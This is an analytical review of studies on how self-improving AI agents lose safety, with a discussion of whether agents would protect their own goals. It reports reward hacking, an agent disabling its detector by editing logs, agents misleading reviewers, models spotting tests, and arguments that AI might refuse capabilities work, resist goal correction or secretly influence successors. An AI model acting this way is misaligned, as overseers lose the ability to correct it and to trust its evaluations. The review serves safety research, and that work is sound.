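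SEAgent, which learns to use a computer by practising on tasks of increasing difficulty, showed a similar decline in safety. On 140 risky cases, it completed the unsafe action 39.5% of the time before training and 55.3% afterwards. The rate rose from 18.2% to 71.4% for phishing websites but fell in one of the ten categories. Each category had only about 14 cases. In one example, a user asked the agent to put a horrific picture in an ordinary video to frighten people on social media. The agent refused before training but started the task afterwards.

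In both systems, the change came from retraining, in which rewards or practice on tasks shaped the new weights. The experiments had no outer loop that compared many versions and kept the best. Shao and colleagues hypothesize that repeated practice may strengthen a model's focus on completing tasks until it neglects safety. That would be closer to a change of aims, but the retrained agent may instead have become worse at recognizing harmful requests, or it may recognize them as well as before but have lost the habit of refusing.

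### What an agent remembers

The largest drop in refusals occurred without any change to the model. SE-Agent, a coding agent unrelated to SEAgent, writes down strategies from past tasks and reads them before new ones. Shao and colleagues ran it with Qwen3-Coder-480B for three rounds on 50 SWE-bench Verified problems, then gave the model the 160 RedCode-Gen requests with and without the accumulated notes. The model refused 99.4% of the requests (all but one) without the notes and 54.4% with them. The rate of successful harmful answers rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, so about a quarter of the answers given with the notes were neither refusals nor successes.

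The comparison changed the system prompt as well as the agent's experience. Without the notes, the prompt was one sentence describing the model as a helpful coding assistant. With them, it was much longer and included an instruction to learn from earlier successes and use the strategies and memories to complete the current task. That instruction may discourage refusals. When Shao and colleagues told the model to treat the memories only as a reference, refusals rose to 66.9%, so the way the prompt presents the notes does affect refusals. A control with the same instructions but notes on an unrelated subject would help separate the effect of the notes' content from that of the longer prompt.

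The added context therefore caused the drop, not selection on a score that didn't measure safety. The model's weights were the same in both conditions, so removing the notes and the new instructions should restore the refusals. The drop is better described as a change in behaviour than as a new aim, although it would be just as serious for anyone using the agent with its memory on.

An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from its past successes. In another experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave a model three past successes, three past failures and a new request. The leading models often copied what had worked before, even when it was against the interests of the user or the company. In one case, a medical agent reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. The rate of unsafe responses averaged 71.8% across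 the models, compared with zero without the memories. But because the researchers wrote the memories themselves, the experiment doesn't show how often a self-improving agent would collect such misleading experience.

In another experiment, an agent built its own memory over 100 rounds of simulated customer service. It behaved steadily until it granted an unreasonable refund request between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. It then began to favour refunds, and its safety score collapsed at round 60. This looks like reward hacking through memory, since the agent learned to pursue good ratings at the company's expense. However, the rating instructions printed in the paper describe a sales test in which a representative gets a high score only by lying about a product. If the customer service run used those instructions, its feedback encouraged bad behaviour from the start.

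The tool experiments are harder to interpret as evidence of a change. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. In the first task of each pair, an agent could write a tool, such as one that unpacks archive files. Reusing the tool in the second task could be dangerous, for example if the new archive contained a malicious file path. Across eight models, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. But Shao and colleagues did not compare them with agents that had to write new code for the second task, and those agents might have made the same mistakes. In another test, agents had to turn public software projects into tools, and even the best model refused only 7.3% of the projects that contained hidden malicious code. The agents may have had this serious weakness before any self-improvement.

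### Was self-improvement the cause?

Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) make this objection more generally in *SEABENCH*. They argue that the earlier study showed lower average safety after self-improvement but did not show that particular self-made changes, rather than chance or some other factor, caused individual failures. To address this, they built a benchmark that compares each self-improving agent with a paired agent that never changes itself.

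Two agents work as personal assistants for a fictional user, with access to 89 files of emails, calendars, medical records and other data. One agent can edit either its standing instructions, its memory procedures or its tools. It first does ordinary tasks and gets feedback on how well it completes them, but never on safety. The researchers then switch off self-editing and give both agents new tasks that test whether a habit from the earlier tasks has become harmful. For example, an assistant might learn to combine all available information for a medical appointment, and then do the same when an employer asks a question. Every safety test has a solution that involves nothing unsafe.

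If $J_{\text{safe}}(A; Q)$ is the average rate at which agent $A$ respects the safety rule on tasks drawn from a distribution $Q$, then self-improvement has made the agent less safe when

$$J_{\text{safe}}(A_K; Q) < J_{\text{safe}}(A_0; Q)$$

Das and colleagues report that, across three models (Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna), self-improving agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests (43.9%), while the same agents before any changes failed none. The self-improving agents also completed more of the tasks in these tests, 47.2% compared with 35.7%.

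But the zero is largely a result of how Das and colleagues chose the 720 tests. They started with safety tests that the unchanged agent had passed. A language model then revised each test up to five times to find versions that the self-improving agent failed and the unchanged one passed. Das and colleagues acknowledge that the cases they found may not be representative.

Such a search can also find a difference between the agents by luck. If self-improvement had no effect and each agent independently failed any test a quarter of the time, the self-improving agent would fail while the other passed in about 19% of attempts. Over the original test and five revisions, the chance of seeing this at least once would be about 71%. The researchers counted a failure only if a language model also judged that an earlier self-edit had contributed to it, so their figure depends heavily on those judgements.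 The judge was Kimi K2.5, one of the three models under test. Running the chosen tests again would show how much of the difference was luck.

A fairer comparison includes every version of the tests that the search tried.

| Result across 3,435 attempts | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improving agent failed | 1,105 | 32.2% |
| Unchanged agent failed | 833 | 24.3% |
| Only the self-improving agent failed | 514 | 15.0% |
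| Only the unchanged agent failed | 242 | 7.0% |

The gap is now about eight percentage points, and in 242 attempts the self-improving agent was the safer of the two. A gap this large would be very unlikely by chance if the attempts were independent, but many are revisions of the same test. The search was also still looking for failures by the self-improving agent. Even so, this gives better evidence than the earlier before-and-after comparisons did that self-edits can make an agent less safe. It suggests a moderate average effect, with some much worse cases.

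Das and colleagues also say that the pairing attributes a failure to the self-improvement process as a whole. Tracing it to one edit would require a second agent identical except for that edit. These changes arose as the agents wrote new rules or tools in response to feedback on their tasks and carried them forward. No outer loop searched for high scores by breeding from the best of many candidates.

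Some of the edits were still relevant to the agent's values. Standing instructions that began as help with one task turned into rules for "all future" tasks and overrode an earlier safety instruction. The share of Kimi K2.5's reasoning traces in which the model overrode a safety boundary rose from 20.8% to 39.2%. These traces come from the selected tests, so they probably exaggerate the usual effect. The model may also have been following its new written rules without having any new aim of its own. But a standing instruction to share everything can matter as much as an aim in practice, because the agent applies it to tasks nobody had in mind when it was written.

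Agents that edited their tools failed most often, in 55.8% of the selected tests, compared with 38.8% for those that edited their instructions and 37.1% for those that edited their memory procedures. One tool built by an agent removed sensitive details only if the agent calling it requested this, so that agent could leak private information even if its instructions were unchanged and its reasoning contained nothing suspicious.

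## Can better tests close the gap?

AFlow and Absolute Zero could refuse fewer harmful requests without penalty because their scores counted only correct answers to ordinary tasks. The obvious remedy is to measure safety during the search too. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a system like the Darwin Gödel Machine might even improve its own safeguards if its evaluation rewarded them. The results depend heavily on how the loop combines the safety measurement with the performance score.

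### Adding safety to the score

The simplest method is a weighted sum. Let $P$ be the percentage of tasks an agent solves and $S$ the percentage of occasions on which it asks before deleting files. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the score is

$$J = 0.7P + 0.3S$$

A hard constraint instead sets a minimum for $S$, here 85%, and ranks only the candidates that meet it, by $P$ alone.

| Agent | Tasks solved | Asks before deleting | Weighted sum | Meets the constraint? |
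|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 50% | 90% | 62.0 | Yes |
| Candidate | 60% | 72% | 63.6 | No |

The candidate passes under the weighted sum but fails the constraint. Under these weights, a gain of three points in tasks solved offsets a loss of seven points in asking. An agent that solved every task and never asked would score 70 and beat both agents in the table. With a larger weight on safety, it would take a larger gain in tasks solved to offset the same loss in asking, but the sum would still allow the trade.

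A constraint does not reward exceeding the minimum, so $S$ can still fall from 90% to 85%. The constraint also needs a fixed reference. If it only required each agent to stay within two points of its parent, $S$ could fall by 40 points in 20 generations.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a search in which the choice made a large difference. Twelve AI agents spent a week training the language model GLM-4-32B to behave more safely on ten measures at once. Safety was the goal and helpfulness was the constraint, because a model can look safer simply by refusing more requests. The search rejected any version that refused harmless requests measurably more often than the model did before this training.

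The highest-scoring version reached 48.02 out of 100, but the loop rejected it and kept one that scored 21.61. A judge model rated excessive refusal on a scale from 1 to 10, giving the rejected version 1.871 and the kept one 1.047. A weighted sum would have ranked the rejected version higher unless it subtracted more than 32 points of score for each point of excessive refusal. Excessive refusal contributed to 69 of the run's 73 rejections.

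The search also pushed candidates up to the limit. The winning version passed with no margin, and in a similar run with the larger Qwen2.5-72B, the winner passed by 0.001. Some versions that really exceed a limit will pass because of measurement error. If breaking the limit also raises the score, the winner is especially likely to be one of them.

### How much evidence to demand

In *Masked Erosion*, a rule that required a statistically significant gain accepted far fewer pointless deletions than a simple comparison did. A long search weakens this protection. If each of 80 useless edits has a 5% chance of passing, the loop will accept four on average. To keep the chance of accepting even one useless edit below 5% over the whole run, the loop must limit each one's chance of passing to about 0.06%. It then needs nearly three times as many tasks per edit to keep an 80% chance of accepting a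 real gain.

Even a strict performance test doesn't prevent trade-offs, so the loop also needs evidence about safety. It also matters whether the loop accepts a change by default or requires evidence that the change is safe. In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues protected general abilities with a lenient rule, which rejected a trained model only if it was clearly worse than the original on a test of knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following.

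All ten methods that Chen and colleagues reported lowered the instruction-following score, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. All ten passed because, with 200 test prompts, the rule could reliably catch only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that passing rules out a collapse but doesn't certify that abilities are unchanged. The same rule applied to safety could let through a ten-point loss.

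A stricter rule would accept an edit only with good evidence that any loss of safety is small. Suppose an agent asks before deleting in 90% of cases, and the rule requires 95% confidence that an edit hasn't lowered this rate by three percentage points or more. The test would need about 1,200 cases for each version to have an 80% chance of passing a harmless edit. It would make sense to run it only on candidates that have already passed the performance test.

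### Hiding and protecting the checks

Zhang and colleagues saw less hacking when they hid the detection code, but one agent disabled its detector anyway. Hiding a check makes deliberate cheating harder, yet a loop that selects on the hidden score can still reward a candidate that breaks the check by accident.

It is safer to keep some checks out of the self-improvement loop, as Das and colleagues did with their safety scores. Chen and colleagues told their agents the names of the benchmarks that guided the search but never showed them the test examples. They kept another benchmark entirely secret, in a user account that the agents' account had no permission to read.

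Even a secret test loses some of its independence when researchers use it to make a choice. Chen and colleagues used the secret benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so they ran a separate audit as the final test. Zhou and colleagues warn more generally that using related tasks to create an agent, select it and report its results can make adaptation to the evaluator look like general progress.

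Zhang and colleagues also suggest exploring an unmodifiable part of the system that can evaluate and halt the rest. Most current systems already protect the evaluator. In the detector case, though, the detector's code stayed the same, but the agent changed the logs that the detector read. The protected part therefore has to include everything that the evidence passes through.

In Chen and colleagues' main experiments, the agents handed over a trained model, and a separate evaluator ran it and returned only total scores, so an agent couldn't improve its result by changing how it recorded the model's answers. But protecting an evaluator preserves its mistakes too, so people have to be able to correct it when a search finds a new loophole.

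### Reviewing the edits

The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive records every agent's ancestry, so people can trace a harmful edit and go back to an earlier version. Both are easiest when an agent changes its notes or tools. Zhou and colleagues point out that changes to the agent's architecture, and especially to the model's weights, can affect more decisions and are harder to trace or undo.

People also can't read everything the agents produce. Chen and colleagues' agents proposed 1,601 training methods. An agent had to describe its method in a short paper before training a model, and language models checked the code against the rules and the description. Another monitor later read the full records, including the agents' reasoning.

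The monitor found cheating in 39 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. Ten involved training data that copied a benchmark's format, and eight involved attempts to mislead the reviewer, with some cases in more than one group. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its problem, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked. This is encouraging, but the count leaves out any cheating that the monitor missed, and Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

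Review can fail even if no agent cheats. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that AI-produced safety research may look convincing while containing serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. A search could make this worse, according to a summary from UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, because optimization removes the mistakes that reviewers catch and tends to leave the ones they are least likely to notice. Models that share training data may also make similar errors, which weakens the case for having one model check another.

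Das and colleagues report that monitoring an agent's written reasoning can reduce unsafe behaviour with few false alarms. But monitoring works only if the problem appears in the reasoning, so it could miss the leaky tool from their own experiments.

### Repairing the damage afterwards

Shao and colleagues tried simple repairs on several of the agents that had become less safe. They gave the retrained Absolute Zero model further training on 1,000 pairs of safe examples. For SE-Agent, they added a prompt saying that its memories were only for reference. For AFlow's workflow, they added an instruction to the final-answer step to avoid unsafe solutions.

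| System and measure | Before self-improvement | After | With repair | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero 7B, safe answers on HarmBench | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% | 72% |
| SE-Agent, refusals on RedCode-Gen | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% | 28% |
| AFlow workflow, refusals on RedCode-Gen | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% | 24% |

None of the repairs restored the original level. Retraining looks best, but it had only a small loss to repair. The percentages are consistent with a test of 400 requests. If that was the size, retraining added a net 13 safe answers, some of which may be due to chance. Retraining also required outside data and human supervision, and another round of self-improvement could undo the gain.

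The choice of training method may affect safety more than a repair does. When Shao and colleagues trained the 7B Coder model to imitate correct solutions from the self-improvement run, its safe-answer rate on HarmBench fell to 52.25%, compared with 63.5% under the usual training by reward. That gap is more than three times the gain from the repair, although the two experiments used different versions of the model.

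SE-Agent still solved 60% of 50 coding problems with the memory prompt, so there was no measured loss in performance. A prompt also helped Qwen3-235B refuse malicious software projects. When told to judge whether a project was safe before turning it into a tool, it refused 69.0% of the malicious ones, up from 7.3%. A fair test of this prompt would also need harmless projects, because a model can catch every malicious one by refusing every project.

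People can repair a problem only after they discover it. Shao and colleagues call their workflow repair a "patch" because they added it only after finding which step was unsafe. Before the search, it would have been hard to predict that AFlow would add that step.

### Aiming the search at known failures

The best evidence that black-box search can improve value-relevant behaviour comes from the main experiments by Chen and colleagues, whose study appears on Anthropic's alignment blog under a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an earlier system that also used an agent to reduce failures such as sycophancy through fine-tuning, but the newer study covers more failures and has stronger tests.

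It covers ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and reward hacking. For each, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing ways to retrain a small language model. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. The agents could build on one another's results but could not use a stronger model's answers as training data.

Three to five benchmarks guided each search. Chen and colleagues measured progress on a benchmark by how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the new model closed:

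$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

If a model improves from 0.6 to 0.8, for instance, it closes half the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, which penalizes uneven progress. Closing 80%, 50% and 10% of three gaps gives 34%, compared with an ordinary average of 47%. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark gets an overall score of zero. This makes it much harder to offset one failure with success elsewhere than it would be under a weighted sum.

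For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on the secret benchmark. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also did better in almost every comparison in Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model invents situations to provoke bad behaviour and another judges the target's responses.

These are real held-out tests, but the secret benchmarks were fairly close to the ones that guided the search. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose benchmarks that shared an underlying cause of failure. For example, they distinguished lying under pressure from lying on instruction, and tested only whether a remedy for one kind of lying carried over to new cases of the same kind. For power seeking, the secret test used different games from the same collection of text adventures.

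Using several benchmarks was essential. When a team optimized for only one prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap there. On two others, it closed 2.0% of the gap and widened it by 11.9%. In a larger trial, three teams each optimized for a different jailbreak benchmark. All three made progress on their own benchmark, but the average change on the tests they had not seen was close to zero.

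Even with several benchmarks, a higher score didn't always mean safer behaviour. The best deception method closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks. In the Petri audit, where 1 is safest and 10 is worst, it lowered the rating only from 7.5 to 5.7, and a method from the middle of the ranking did just as well, at 5.4. Petri is a demanding measure because it rates the worst behaviour anywhere in a conversation. Still, on this evidence, improvements beyond the middle of the deception ranking may have raised benchmark scores without making behaviour much safer.

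Chen and colleagues also compared the agents with 28 experienced human researchers. The agents' best methods beat the researchers' methods on all seven failures for which the researchers had proposed ideas. Chen and colleagues say the comparison was uneven, because the agents could test and revise about 150 methods while the researchers could not revise theirs.

The study comes closest to self-improvement in an experiment with Anthropic's own models. Claude Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. However, the Petri audit that produced these scores had also guided the search.

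In every experiment, the agents changed another model rather than themselves. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would survive the extensive further training on other tasks that a system would have to do to keep improving itself. Their results are good evidence that a search can reduce a failure people already know how to measure, but much weaker evidence that a search for better performance can avoid causing new failures.

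### What the tests leave out

A search can't reduce a failure that no test measures. Chen and colleagues name this as a main weakness of their approach, since some failures may be new, or too rare in weaker models for anyone to have written a benchmark for them. They propose a tool that would turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a full test. That could shorten the delay between discovery and repair, but someone would still have to notice the first examples.

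Rare failures are also hard to rule out with an existing test. If an agent has no failures in $n$ independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ (at 95% confidence). The audit in the GLM-4-32B run used 548 conversations. If an audit of that size found no failures, the true rate could still be about 0.5%, or roughly 5,500 failures in a million similar conversations.

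A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. Suppose it recognizes half of its tests and behaves safely in all of those, but in only 80% of the rest. It will score 90%. A change that helps it recognize more tests will raise its score without making it safer in use, and an outer loop will tend to keep that change.

Chen and colleagues tried to prevent this in their larger runs by rejecting versions that showed more awareness of being tested. A judge model rated signs of awareness from 1 (no sign) to 10 (the model says, unprompted, that it is in a test and explains how it knows). Before training, GLM-4-32B averaged 1.000 and Qwen2.5-72B averaged 1.002. These low ratings are reassuring, but a model that recognized the test without showing it would also get a 1.

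### Looking inside the model

Inspecting a model's internal states could help because it doesn't rely on how the model behaves in a test. A model that hides a tendency during an audit might still have an internal pattern that reveals it. Researchers could also compare the model before and after an edit and find a difference that no test had triggered.

Testers who detected a change inside a model would still need to know what it means. In Chen and colleagues' sycophancy experiment, 74% of the agents' methods adjusted the model's internal activity, typically by pushing it away from a direction associated with sycophancy. Finding such a direction generally requires examples of sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers. Testers would have no such examples for a failure that nobody has thought of. A test that flagged any large internal change wouldn't need examples, but it would also flag many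 useful edits.

An internal measurement can become a target too. If the outer loop uses it to select candidates, some may score better on it without any change in behaviour. The measurement is more trustworthy as an audit that plays no part in choosing candidates.

When an agent changes only its scaffold, the problem may be in the scaffold rather than the model. In the AFlow search, for example, the refusals disappeared in the step that combined the model's answers, so comparing the model's weights before and after the search would have shown no difference.

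## Would an agent that wants to keep its values change itself this way?

Tests, reviews and inspections are ways for people to guard an agent's values. An agent with goals of its own would have a reason to guard them too, and that reason counts against accepting a change because of its score. The full argument runs like this:

1. An agent will usually achieve more of its goal if its future versions still pursue that goal.
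2. A change that raises the agent's score can also alter its goal, and the score may not show this.
3. The agent understands the danger.
4. The expected loss from an altered goal outweighs the expected gain in performance.
5. The agent should therefore refuse changes that have only a score in their favour, or insist on understanding them first.

Theorists have proved versions of the first claim for idealized agents. The next three depend on facts about real agents, and experiments with self-improving systems have not settled them. None of the searches tested whether an agent would reject a higher-scoring edit to protect an aim of its own.

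### Why an agent would protect its goals

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that almost all self-improving systems would protect their utility functions from change. In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he gave the example of an agent that loves books until a mutation, or a suggestion from an arsonist, gives it the goal of burning them, which makes it worse than useless by its original standards.

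Omohundro also expected such systems to want to improve themselves, because an agent benefits from a better algorithm for the rest of its existence. But a subtle change to its goals would last just as long, so he concluded that a system would want to understand itself in detail before changing anything. Omohundro's agent needs self-understanding to protect its goals, whereas Yudkowsky's seed AI needed it largely for speed.

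He allowed three exceptions. A utility function might refer to its own stored value, so that the agent gains by rewriting it. The function might take up so much memory that deleting unused parts is worthwhile. Or the agent might deter an enemy by giving itself a real desire for revenge and letting the enemy see it.

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Tom Everitt and colleagues worked out when the argument holds. In their model, each time the agent acts, it also chooses the policy, or rule for acting, that it will follow at the next step. Its choice depends on how it evaluates the future.

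| Type of agent | Whose goals does it use to judge the future? | Does it foresee how a change will affect its actions? | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Those it will have after the change | Not necessarily | Gives itself a goal that is always satisfied |
| Ignorant | Its present ones | No | Has no preference, so it may damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | Its present ones | Yes | Makes only changes that are harmless by its present goals |

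Suppose a chess program discovers a bug that lets it replace its goal of winning with a function that always returns the maximum. A hedonistic agent makes the replacement. A realistic agent sees that its later self would stop trying to win, and leaves its goal alone. It values an action $a$, taken after the history $h$, at

$$Q(h,a) = E\left[u(h') + \gamma V^{\pi'}(h')\right]$$

Here $h'$ is the history one step later, $u$ is the agent's present utility function, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The action also selects the next policy, $\pi'$, and $V^{\pi'}$ is the value of letting that policy take over, measured by $u$. A policy that pursued a different goal would have a low $V^{\pi'}$, so the agent would not choose it. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) contains an earlier proof for agents that modify themselves only when they strictly gain by it.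 Everitt and colleagues extended the result to agents that may also make changes of equal value.

The proof assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do, and Everitt and colleagues name relaxing this assumption as an important next step. An agent that accepts a change because it scored well knows only how $\pi'$ performed on some tasks, so the theorem doesn't imply that the agent should refuse the change. The agent has to estimate what else the change might have done, and introspection is currently a poor guide to that.

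Goal preservation can also be bad for people. If designers give a realistic agent the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to correct the function. It may also switch off its own ability to learn new values or to explore, if these lower its expected utility as measured by its current utility function.

### Salib's argument

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, disputes the assumption, often made in discussions of AI risk, that a capable system would improve itself as soon as it could. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) applies the usual reasons for people to fear a more capable AI to an AI that is deciding whether to create one. The economist Joshua Gans had made a similar case with formal models. Salib considers it excellent but says it relied on two debatable assumptions. One is that an AI could not solve the alignment problem, which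 is the problem of giving a more capable system the goals its creator intends.

Salib gives two reasons why copying an AI's goal into its successor may not solve the problem. First, the goal may refer to the agent that has it. If an AI wants to maximize the number of paper clips it makes itself, a successor with the same goal will want to maximize the number that the successor makes, and the two will compete for metal.

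Second, the goal an AI learns may differ from the objective its designers programmed. In one experiment that Salib cites, researchers rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. During training, there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers then put the agent in a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were now useless. An AI can copy its programmed objective into a differently trained successor, but to copy the values it learned, it would first have to find how they are encoded across billions of parameters.

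Salib then asks in what order AI systems will acquire three abilities: improving themselves, recognizing the danger of doing so, and aligning an improved version. He thinks recognizing the danger is the easiest and alignment the hardest. Most people can follow the argument for AI risk, few can advance the state of the art in machine learning, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore expects a period when an AI could improve itself but would prefer not to. He predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability, at least if AI systems have any say in it.

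Black-box search weakens the case for this order. Salib assumes that an agent needs some awareness of its goals to improve itself deliberately, and he sets aside outside selection as less reliable than directed research. But the Darwin Gödel Machine used outside selection to produce much better coding agents, and it did not require them to be aware of their own goals. Search with a language model is also far more directed than the lucky accidents Salib had in mind.

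Salib could answer that such systems fall outside his definition. He excludes tools that people use to improve AI if those tools have no awareness of their goals, although he calls them a serious danger. That reply would preserve his argument but make it apply to fewer systems. In nearly all current systems, an outer loop written by people selects which changes to keep. An agent's reluctance would matter only if it could refuse to write an edit or sabotage one.

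### Replies to Salib

One reply is that the agent may have no settled goal to protect. Salib says his argument doesn't require an AI to have real desires, only to act as if it did. But an agent built on a language model may act as if it had one goal in one context and a different goal in the next. It might explain the danger of self-modification fluently when asked, then rewrite its own code when the next prompt tells it to. The online essay *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* concedes that current systems lack the agency to be persuaded by its argument. It predicts that this will change, because research without close supervision requires the same strategic awareness that would let a system see the danger.

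Another reply is that an agent can gain a lot without changing its goals. Salib posted a shorter version of his paper on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. Wei Dai responded there that people already improve themselves through medication and practice without much fear. He said that if he were a mind running on a computer, he would happily accept faster processors. He would hesitate to alter his core algorithms, but he thought he could improve a lot by adding something like a calculator or a search engine. Another commenter suggested that an agent could use better models of the world, more copies of itself, and narrow AI systems that act on its behalf.

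Salib agreed that some improvements carry less risk, and said his argument concerns those that could plausibly cause unplanned changes in goals. He suspected that the safer ones would also do less to transform an agent's abilities. The Darwin Gödel Machine's results suggest that scaffold changes alone can improve those abilities quite a lot. But scaffold changes can alter what an agent refuses, as one did in the AFlow search. An agent that wanted to protect its values would have to check how its parts work together, even if it never retrained itself.

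A third commenter proposed that an agent could change itself in small steps, check each one and restore a backup if anything went wrong. Salib answered that a successor with different goals would want to keep them, so it wouldn't restore the backup. This is a good objection if the changed agent makes the decision, but not if the original keeps running and tests a copy, or if an outer loop controls an archive of earlier versions. Even then, someone has to notice that the goals have changed, and the commenter offered no new way to do that.

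### Trusting a successor

In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied a strict version of this problem using "tiling" agents, which create successors that reason the same way they do. Suppose an agent acts only on what it can prove in some formal system, and wants a successor that does the same. To approve the successor in general, the agent would have to prove that everything the system proves is true. Löb's theorem implies that no consistent system of this kind can prove this about itself. The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker system, but then each generation can prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found only partial solutions.

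An agent that settles for strong evidence doesn't need such a proof, but it accepts some risk with every change. If each change preserves its values with probability $p$, and the changes are independent, the chance that its values survive $n$ changes is $p^n$. A check that catches some bad changes lowers the risk at each step.

| Check on each change | Risk that gets through | Values intact after 10 changes | Values intact after 100 changes |
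|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 90% | 37% |
| Catches half of the bad changes | 0.5% | 95% | 61% |
| Catches nine in ten | 0.1% | 99% | 90% |

A second check that also catches half of the bad changes would raise the figure from 61% to 78% if it caught half of those the first check missed. If both checks missed the same changes, the figure would stay at 61%.

The 1% is an assumption, and there is no good measurement to replace it. The risk may also vary between agents. If half of them face no risk and the other half face 2% per change, the average is still 1%, but 57% of agents keep their values through 100 changes. Values may also shift by degrees, and a later change may partly reverse an earlier one. The calculation treats every loss as complete and permanent, which is most accurate when the changed agent decides what happens next.

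*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* is more hopeful about long chains. It points out that each generation has to align only a slightly more capable successor. AI systems might also invent better interpretability tools, and might interpret another AI's internal states more easily than people do because the two "think" in a similar way.

Smaller steps make each comparison easier, but an agent needs more of them to make the same progress. If each of ten steps has a 5% risk of changing the agent's values, the values stay intact about 60% of the time. With 100 smaller steps, the risk per step must be about 0.5% or less to match that. Making steps ten times smaller therefore helps only if the risk per step falls by more than a factor of ten.

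### Is the risk worth taking?

Even an agent that cares only about its present goal might accept these odds. The basic reason, given on the web page *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, is that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more intelligence.

Suppose a change would let an agent achieve 2% more of its goal, but has a 1% chance of replacing that goal with an irrelevant one, after which the agent achieves nothing. Its expected achievement is then

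$$0.99 \times 1.02 = 1.0098$$

times the present level, so it should accept. After 100 such changes, the expected level is 2.65 times the original, although the agent has probably lost its goal by then. The average is high because the 37% of agents that keep the goal achieve about seven times as much as they did at the start.

The answer changes if a failure produces an agent that works against the original goal, like Omohundro's book burner. If that agent does as much harm as the present agent does good, the same change lowers the expected level to 0.9998, and the present agent should refuse it. Most of Salib's examples are of this kind, because the successors in them compete with their creators and may destroy them. A creator would have much less reason for caution if its successor merely lost interest in paper clips.

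Refusing may not preserve the present situation either. *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* argues that a model has little to gain from building its successor, since the developer will discard the old model once the new one is ready. But the developer might also discard a model that refuses. If the model expects to be replaced whatever it does, a risky change that keeps its goal 37% of the time could look better to it than a successor trained by someone else. Secretly trying to influence that successor could also look better, and that would be worse for the people in charge.

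Showing that an agent should refuse therefore requires estimates of how likely its values are to be altered, not just the possibility that they could be. It also requires estimates of how bad the altered agent would be and what would happen if the agent did nothing, and a black-box score doesn't provide any of these estimates.

### Competition and caution

Understanding a change takes time that a less careful rival can spend on the next one. Suppose a careful agent, or the developer that runs it, starts $L$ weeks ahead of a rival. If checking slows it to a fraction $f$ of the rival's speed, the rival catches up after

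$$T = \frac{L}{1-f}$$

weeks. With a lead of 26 weeks, a developer could work at half speed for a year before losing it. If the checks cost only a tenth of its speed, the lead would last five years. A developer with no lead falls behind immediately, however cheap the checks are. So a secure leader can afford caution, and making the checks cheaper may do as much for safety as persuading people to want them.

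The formula assumes steady speeds, but one commenter on *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* guessed that once a leading AI can solve problems that take top researchers a year, a lead of a few months might let it improve carefully and still pull further ahead, because a more capable system improves faster. The same effect would help a careless rival that overtook it. The guess also assumes no competition within the leading company.

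Nick Bostrom's 2004 essay "The Future of Human Evolution" describes what might happen if no leader is secure. He argued that competition in a future population of digital minds could favour those that give up whatever doesn't help them compete, including things that people value for their own sake, such as humour, play and art. He thought that preventing this would require a "singleton", a single top-level authority able to limit competition.

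Caution about one's own values could disappear in the same way. Every cautious agent could stay cautious while careless ones gained users and computing power, whereas drift within one search requires an agent to change.

Salib thinks AI systems might cooperate better than people do. There may be only a few at first, identical copies could predict one another, and agents could reveal their plans by showing their code. But he acknowledges that for an agent whose plans depend on its weights, showing the code would help only if others could interpret those weights. He also suggests that the situation may resemble a stag hunt, in which each player is willing to hold back if it trusts the others to do so, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by breaking the agreement.

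One commenter on *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* warns that AI systems would face the same pressure as people to think that a rival will go ahead anyway, and that their methods for aligning a successor are probably good enough. One reply is that people race partly because they are unsure the danger is real, and that more capable systems might settle that question. Another commenter recalls a tabletop exercise in which misaligned AIs refused to build a superintelligence that they didn't expect to control. This suggests that people find the reasoning natural, but it is very weak evidence about what real systems would do.

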